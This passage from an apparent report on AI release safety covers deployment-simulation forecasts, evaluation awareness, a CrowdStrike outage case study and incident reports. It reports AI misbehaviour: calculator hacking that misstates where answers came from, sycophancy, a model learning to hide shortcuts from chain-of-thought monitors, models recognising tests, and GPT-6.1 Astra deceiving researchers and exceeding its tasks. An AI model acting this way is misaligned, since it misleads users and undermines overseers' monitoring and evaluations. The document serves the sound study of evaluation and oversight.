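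The 12-of-13 result looks better partly because it compares one simulation with another. The simulations estimated harassment at 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the live rates were 32.0 and 70.4. Both estimates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase. Errors that affect both simulations tend to cancel out, so the shop should replay its old conversations with both the old agent and the new one, and rely more on the difference between their rates than on either rate alone.

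### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, if a user asks for 17.5% of 2,360, it might type the calculation into the browser and present the answer as something it looked up. The answer may be correct, but the model has misled the user about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1.

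The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study. To find the cause, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own live conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. That let them split the error in two:

forecast / live rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / live rate)

The first ratio shows the effect of using old conversations, since both of its terms use the same model and simulated setting. The second shows the effect of the simulated setting, since both of its terms use the same model and source of conversations. These effects can offset each other. If old conversations double the estimate and an unrealistic setting halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

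Most of the largest errors came from the test setting. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. A mismatch like this, or like the shop's outdated system prompt, can make a forecast wrong as easily as it can cause problems in a release.

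OpenAI considers this good news, because it is easier to make a simulation more realistic than to predict what users will ask. That seems right for releases as similar as these four. A model with new abilities would attract requests that old conversations don't contain, and the study did not test such a model.

Old conversations also go out of date. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent traffic would have been better.

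### Simulating an agent's tools

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and databases that keep changing. An unreleased model acting on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

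To measure realism, a third model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the live ones. The researchers also forecast rates for the next model, GPT-5.5, but the paper doesn't compare those forecasts with the model's later behaviour. OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on internal coding traffic.

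Outside auditors don't have such logs, so the researchers tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times, but the predictions were still accurate enough to be useful. In a companion post, OpenAI says the predictions were worst where current use has diverged most from WildChat, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

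### How rare a new misbehaviour the audit could find

The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's replies, or about one in 35,000. This threshold depends on the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. A behaviour at the threshold would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance of missing at least one this way would be at most 5%.

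The audit of live conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the audit always finds a behaviour that occurs ten times, but there is little evidence for this. In a retrospective run, the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so it would have revealed the behaviour before release. But this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find a behaviour fifty times rarer. GPT-5.4 showed no new misbehaviour, so its release could not test whether the simulation would have caught any.

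A rate just under the threshold can still produce many failures. At the shop's 20,000 conversations a day, with one reply each, that rate would mean about one failure every two days.

The forecast and its later check also depend on the same graders. If the graders can't recognise some kind of deception, they will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. For misaligned conduct, the graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. For example, a fabricated fact counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models' written reasoning contains less of this evidence, the predicted and observed rates could both fall even if behaviour stays the same.

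### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

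Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They also looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded. The table gives their figures for the share of conversations that showed each sign.

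| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

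The first column is less alarming than it looks because the detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions like AIME problems. Identifying a test when asked is also different from acting on that knowledge.

A monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in live use. A good result on tests like these is weak evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

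Results vary widely between tests, though. One large test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, accounts for nearly all of the 26.8% in the table. In eight of the fifteen scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. Some handcrafted tests may therefore be more usable than the averages suggest.

Simulated conversations came close to live ones on all three measures. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this comparison, but in a real forecast the earlier replies come from an older model, and the candidate model might notice that it didn't write them. GPT-5.4's results are reassuring on this point, because its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations and in 2.2 of 100,000 in live use.

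Models sometimes suspect they are being tested even in conversations with real users. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated conversations.

Test recognition remains a problem in newer models. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved in its tests but recognised that it was being tested so often that Apollo could infer little about its alignment from the low rates.

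### Why rare, severe misuse still needs adversarial tests

Deployment simulation is useful for finding misbehaviour that occurs fairly often in ordinary conversations. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it could still happen several times a day in a model with hundreds of millions of users.

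Researchers can find rarer failures with the same number of replays if they replay risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and one kind of failure occurs only in those. If the failure happens once in ten million conversations overall, it happens once in 10,000 of the risky ones. Replaying 100,000 risky conversations should then produce about ten failures, as many as replaying 100 million conversations chosen at random. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. It works only if the researchers know which conversations are risky, and if old conversations contain the kind of request that leads to the failure.

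Deliberate misuse often fails the second condition. Attackers try new methods until one works, and a model that is better at chemistry may attract people who had no reason to use its predecessor. Replaying more of last month's traffic won't turn up their messages, but red-teamers can write similar ones before release. OpenAI still uses red-teamers, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports results on difficult requests from real use and on adversarial human red-teaming.

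Red-teaming can't replace the forecast either. If a red team gets dangerous instructions out of a model in 3 of 500 attempts, the developer knows the safeguards can fail, but not how many attackers will try or how persistent they will be. When one success could do great harm, the developer has reason to fix the weakness without first estimating how often people will exploit it.

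## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, stage by stage

Replayed conversations and red-team attacks reveal a failure only if somebody's input triggers it. When a failure gets past every check, investigators can sometimes work out why each one missed it. The security company CrowdStrike published such an investigation after its update crashed millions of Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The fault was in ordinary code, not in an AI model, but the company traced it through the same stages an AI system goes through.

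The update was for Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software for laptops and servers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a congressional hearing record, describes grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency lines, and cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

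Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. At first, technicians had to restart each crashed computer by hand, delete the file and restart it again. CrowdStrike introduced automated recovery on July 22, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), the written statement of the executive who appeared at the hearing. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

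### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Falcon's sensor is a program on each computer that watches for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a program in the kernel can see the whole system, start before most malware does and resist attempts to disable it. But kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary application, so one error can crash the whole computer.

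CrowdStrike changes the sensor's behaviour by releasing new versions of the code and, between releases, by sending out content files with rules about what the sensor should look for. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company sent 10 to 12 content updates a day and treated them as configuration rather than code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the fault. Sensor version 7.11, released on February 28, 2024, added a template for rules about one way Windows programs pass data to each other. Engineers fill in the template's fields to make a rule. The template declared 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

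The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard accepts anything and the sensor didn't have to read the value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. The interpreter, the part of the sensor that applies the rules, tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory, treated it as an address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

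### How each check missed it

At build time, CrowdStrike's tools did not compare the two numbers. This check is simple, and the company developed one on the day of the outage.

The tests before release included 12 automated cases, which engineers had chosen to represent typical use. All 12 had a wildcard in the 21st field. On March 5, CrowdStrike ran a stress test to see whether the template would overload a computer or produce too many alerts. The test used a rule that matched every possible value, which was reasonable for that purpose but meant that the 21st field was again a wildcard. The first four live rules, sent out between March 5 and April 24, also had a wildcard in that field.

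Microsoft had also certified the sensor's kernel code. CrowdStrike says certification uses the content files available at the time. Version 7.11 came out six days before the first live file for this template, so Microsoft's tests had no live rule of this type to run.

The last check before release on July 19 was the validator, a program that examines each content file. It compared the new rules with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both and passed the rules. The tool that engineers use to write rules gets its fields from the same definition. Because the validator checked the rules only against that definition, it could not detect a mismatch between the definition and the sensor. Nobody ran the new rules on a real sensor before release.

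CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for the sensor's code, but it sent content files to all customers at once. New versions of the code went to the company's own computers first and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

At runtime, the interpreter had no bounds check to confirm that the list had a 21st entry before reading it. It did check whether the address it had read was empty, but the stray value wasn't, so it passed the check. CrowdStrike had also designed the interpreter to recover from errors in content files, but it couldn't recover from this one because Windows halts when kernel code reads from an invalid address.

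### Which fixes would have been enough

The table lists the later fixes and the stages where they apply. The dates are from the root cause analysis, CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) and Meyers's testimony. "By August 6" means a fix was in place when CrowdStrike published its analysis. The last column is a judgment about what each fix would have done on its own.

| Stage | What let the fault through | Later fix | Effect of this fix alone |
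|---|---|---|---|
| Build | No comparison of 21 with 20 | Automatic comparison, in use July 27 | Prevents the crash |
| Test | Wildcards in the 21st field | Tests with a specific value in every field, by August 6 | Prevents the crash |
| Test | Validator relied on the declared 21 | Check against the values actually supplied, due August 19 | Prevents the crash |
| Test | New rules not run on a sensor | Testing of every new rule, by August 6 | Prevents the crash |
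| Deployment | Release to everyone at once | Staged rollout, by August 6 | Limits the damage |
| Deployment | Customers could not delay content | Customer control over timing, by August 6 | Limits the damage |
| Runtime | No bounds check | Check added July 25, general release due August 9 | Prevents the crash |
| Recovery | Repair by hand | Automated repair, July 22 | Speeds recovery |

Any one of five of the fixes would have prevented the crash. The build-time comparison or a better test would probably have exposed the fault before it reached customers on February 28. A better validator or a trial run would have stopped the July rule but left the fault in the sensor. A bounds check would have kept the sensor running, though the new rule presumably wouldn't have worked. CrowdStrike also corrected the fault itself with an update, due by August 9, that made the sensor supply all 21 values.

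How much a staged rollout would have helped depends on who received the file first. If CrowdStrike had sent it first to its own Windows computers, they would probably have crashed within minutes, and no customer would have noticed. If it had gone first to a random 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. A staged rollout could easily have caught this failure because it was immediate and obvious. The refund shop's canary would be much less likely to catch an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 conversations.

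Letting customers delay updates helps those who choose to wait, provided that others install the updates first. But Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that a sensor with delayed updates is slower to recognise new attacks.

CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* describes a later feature that lets the sensor switch to safe mode automatically when it detects that a computer keeps crashing. This can only speed recovery, because the computer has to crash first. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, but nobody can say whether such a review would have found the mismatch.

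Any one of five fixes would have prevented the outage, so it makes little sense to look for a single root cause. The missing check differs between accounts. CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the validator in its preliminary review in July, then listed six findings in its full analysis two weeks later. Mark Green, who chaired the House committee, thought that staged rollout alone would have prevented the outage.

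### A shared assumption and a decade of success

The tests and the validator both missed the fault because they were based on the same assumption, that the sensor supplied a value for every field in the definition. A tester who doubted this would have had an obvious test to try, a rule with a specific value in the 21st field. The missing bounds check and the release to all customers at once were separate weaknesses, so it is partly fair that Meyers called the outage "a perfect storm", which suggests that several unrelated mistakes coincided.

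Suppose the 12 test cases, the stress test and the validator each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss one fault in 1,000. But all three were certain to miss this fault, because the tests used a wildcard and the validator compared the file with the wrong definition, and neither method could reveal it. This is an extreme case of the covariance problem from the probability models. Repeating the same tests or validation would not have caught the fault.

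CrowdStrike's preliminary review gives three reasons why the company released the new rules: the testing before the template's first use in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these was evidence about a rule that used the 21st field. The earlier rules had run on customers' computers for months, but they all had a wildcard in that field, so running them longer would not have tested it.

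The company's longer record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Meyers said the validator had been in place for over a decade. At 10 to 12 updates a day, ten years would come to about 40,000 updates. Even if none had caused a crash and all were random draws from the same population, one could conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than one update in about 8,700 causes a crash. At eleven updates a day, that still allows a crash roughly every two years. The estimate also doesn't apply to a rule that does something no earlier rule did, because such a rule isn't drawn from the same population.

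### When the safeguard causes the failure

Falcon is itself a runtime check, which customers install to stop attacks. On July 19 it crashed many customers' computers. Representative Carlos Gimenez said at the hearing that a program meant to protect systems had disrupted them.

In the simple probability models, false alarms are the only drawback of an extra check. A real check is also software with its own faults, and it often needs extensive privileges to work. The sensor has to be in the kernel to stop an attacker from switching it off, which is also why its failure stopped everything else on the machine. An operator deciding whether to add a safeguard should therefore compare the harm it prevents with the harm it could cause by failing.

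A safeguard that many organisations share can make them all fail at once. Buying Falcon may have been sensible for each customer, but a single file affected airlines, hospitals and government agencies within the same 78 minutes. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, argued for more diversity among vendors for this reason.

Designers can limit the damage a safeguard can do. Microsoft recommends keeping only a small sensor in the kernel and running everything else, including the code that reads content files, in ordinary programs that can crash and restart. Meyers replied at the hearing that software can crash outside the kernel too, and that security products still need some kernel access, but agreed that a crash in an ordinary program affects only that program, while a kernel crash can stop the whole system.

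The refund shop would face a smaller version of this problem if a badly written rule crashed its fraud monitor. It would have to either stop every refund or let the frauds through, as when a busy server drops checks. The shop should therefore test changes to the monitor's rules as carefully as changes to the agent, even though the rules are only there for protection.

### How far one incident can be trusted as evidence

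An investigation like this is good at showing how a failure happened. CrowdStrike's analysis includes a crash record that shows 20 valid entries, the attempt to read a 21st, and the invalid address at that position. Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and confirmed that the sensor had read memory out of bounds. Microsoft did not trace how the content file led to that read, so the explanation about 21 fields and 20 values rests mainly on CrowdStrike's account. That account closely fits the crash record, though, and it would be hard to learn this sequence of events from a miss rate.

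The investigation cannot show how often each check works, because it starts from a failure that got through and so covers only checks that failed or were missing. The validator might have stopped thousands of bad files over the years, or none. Gimenez asked whether it had ever caught an error like this one, and Meyers said only that it was meant to. Without a count of the bad files it stopped, nobody can calculate the validator's miss rate or tell whether CrowdStrike's checks were worse than its competitors'.

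The fault also looks easier to find in hindsight than it was. Anyone who knows about the 21st field can write a test that exposes it, but the engineers who chose the 12 test cases in advance had many other fields, Windows versions and kinds of activity to consider. Some fixes were also narrowly focused on this fault. For example, an early change to the validator allowed only wildcards in the 21st field of this template, which reliably prevents this crash but not one with a different cause.

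The criticism of the rollout depends less on hindsight. CrowdStrike already released its code in stages, so it knew the method and why it was useful. Symantec, another security company, had also set a precedent. Representative Eric Swalwell told the committee that a faulty Symantec update had crashed customers' computers in 2007, and that the company then began releasing updates incrementally.

Finally, a company that investigates itself chooses how far to trace the causes. In its analysis, CrowdStrike says new rules should go out in stages, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't before, who made that decision or whether anyone objected. Nearly two dozen former employees had told the news site Semafor that the company put speed before quality. In written answers to the committee, CrowdStrike denied that poor quality control had caused the outage. When the committee asked how many employees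 had complained about quality control in the past year, the company did not give a number.

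## Incident reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

A fault in a language model is often harder to notice than the CrowdStrike failure, which customers saw at once because their computers stopped. The model keeps answering, but for some users its answers become a little worse or a little too agreeable. Nine cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to trace at least part of the path from the fault to the people or checks that found it. Three probably began in training, and the other six in the software, settings and instructions around a trained model.

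### A reward for approval in GPT-4o

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

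The fault came from the reward signals, which cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A gradual shift in the weights on different signals can abruptly change which answer scores highest. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.63. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.60. The two answers tie at 75%, so a team that lowered the weight from 90% to 80% would still see the honest answer come out ahead and might think it could safely go further.

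OpenAI had tested the parts of the update separately before combining them. These parts included the user feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The combined model then went through the release checks, where offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can do harm without one. At the design stage, OpenAI had written in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. However, no release test measured sycophancy.

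In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback too. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B test was a poor check on this change.

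The people who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI calls this informal testing "vibe checks" and relies on experienced staff who know the Model Spec well to do it. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against its good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

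The decision may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers express doubts about 70% of the faulty updates but also about 30% of the sound ones. If testers express doubts about an update, the chance that it is faulty is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. That is about twice the original 10% and a good reason to investigate for another week, but about four out of five of these doubts would be false alarms. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had doubted updates that turned out fine.

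OpenAI watched early use for two days after the rollout. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the first users got the update, and the rollback was complete after about five. A staged rollout protects most users only if the early stages last longer than a problem takes to appear. OpenAI finished this rollout in about a day but needed about three to see the problem clearly.

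OpenAI has since changed its release process so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the metrics are good. It gives hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions and has added tests for sycophancy. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers try the model early. It promised to announce even small updates, because it had not announced this one.

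The sycophancy tests check for a fault that OpenAI already knows about. Giving more weight to testers' doubts may be more useful, since people can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, but it will also delay some updates that have no faults.

### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

Anyone who looked for GPT-4o's flattery could see it in its replies, but some training faults also damage the evidence that later checks depend on. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of deception or reward hacking, usually with the help of another model. This check works only as long as the written reasoning tends to show when a model takes a shortcut.

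Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The detailed account, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), includes a training run that put a penalty for shortcuts on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

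- Words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- At the start of training, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, the share was 36.4%.

A model can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about the ones it takes. Here training mostly produced the second result. Someone who measured only what the model wrote would have concluded that the penalty was working well, while the shortcuts were probably becoming more frequent.

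If the 26% rise reflects a real rise in shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have grown from about 11 to about 46. An unchanged monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, rather than models simply writing less about shortcuts as training goes on. But the runs were small, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a full-scale model.

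The damage affects checks at more than one stage. If a model leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning, testers who grade that reasoning before release will miss the shortcut, and so will a monitor that reads the reasoning at runtime. OpenAI's deployment simulation also uses graders that read reasoning. Adding another monitor of the same kind would help little. A check of the finished work, such as running the model's code on tests it has never seen, doesn't depend on what the model wrote about that work.

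Developers can put such pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. A build-time check could prevent this error much more easily than a later check could detect it. For example, a program could confirm before training starts that the grader receives only the model's answer.

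A developer may also not know how much a model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

Tests sometimes stop a model's release. In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially in working without human help. On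 September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches. By GPT-6 Astra, it had an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. The stricter rules appear to have had some force, since OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 when it was only weeks away.

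Bad behaviour in a test is also better evidence than good behaviour, which a model may show only because it recognises the test. If a model deceives its testers, they at least know that it can. But the model may have behaved worse because it took the situation for a game, which would make the result partly a false alarm. The model never had customers, so nobody can settle the question by watching how it behaves with them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

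### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

A model's answers can get worse without any change to its training. In August 2025 users began to complain about the quality of Anthropic's model Claude, and some suspected that the company was lowering it to save money at busy times. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Users should get equally good answers whichever chip and service they use, so engineers have to validate each change on many combinations of the two.

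The longest-lasting bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some ordinary requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. The answers from these servers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over the servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

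Few requests went astray on the other platforms. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A rare fault can affect many people if each of them sends many messages. For example, if 1% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors were less evenly spread, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

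The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic put a wrong setting on its TPU servers. The model then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might include a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug has the longest history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, then picking one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

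On August 26, 2025, they released a rewrite that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been masking another fault. The servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results.

Such a bug is very hard to find by testing. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found matching user reports for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. It then switched to the exact method, which by then took only slightly more computing power.

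In the Swiss cheese model, the workaround was a slice that covered a hole nobody knew about. Engineers often remove a safeguard after fixing the problem it was meant for, and they are usually right to, but this case is a reason to test again afterwards under the load and settings of live use.

### Why the evaluations and canaries missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers made spot checks. It also released changes to small canary groups first. Anthropic says the evaluations failed because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of a task may not change the final score.

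A benchmark could have revealed little about the routing bug. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and Claude normally gets 80% of them right but only 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, Claude gets one or two more wrong than usual, while chance alone typically changes the number of wrong answers by about 13. If 16% go there, as in the worst hour, Claude gets 32 more wrong, which is suspicious but not conclusive from a single run. The benchmark would also have to run on the live servers, because a correctly configured test server would not have the bug.

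Anthropic doesn't separately explain why its canaries failed. One plausible reason is that quality is hard to measure on a small group of users who ask different questions every day. Another is that the serious trouble came from two changes combined, the small misrouting of August 5 and the routine change of August 29.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported, so the engineers often couldn't see the failures they were trying to reproduce. A company might reasonably accept slower investigations to keep users' messages private.

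Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This seems the most valuable change, because the routing bug existed only in the live system.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. All three changes were in the product around the model, so they did not affect customers who used Claude directly through the API.

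On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. More reasoning usually gives better answers, but some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, Claude Code was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

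The evaluations showed the loss, and Anthropic judged it worth accepting. In this report's terms, the fault was in the design, not the testing, because the product did what its makers intended but users didn't want it. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users left it on medium. A company that looked only at users' settings might have concluded that they were satisfied.

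The second change contained a programming bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in a session so that the model can refer to it. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. The program should have done this only once, but it did so again at every later turn in the session, leaving only the latest piece of reasoning. Claude went on editing files and running commands with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

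The code passed review by several people, automated review, unit tests (of small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (of the whole program), automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. If each of those six checks independently missed 20% of bugs, only about one bug in 16,000 would get past them all.

The circumstances explain much of why the checks missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and automated tests presumably seldom wait that long. It also arose from the interaction between Claude Code's session handling, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily find nothing wrong. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when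 staff tried the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause after they started looking.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Given all the relevant code, a reviewer based on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while one based on Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the testers already knew about. Judging the reviewer would also require knowing how often it flags correct code.

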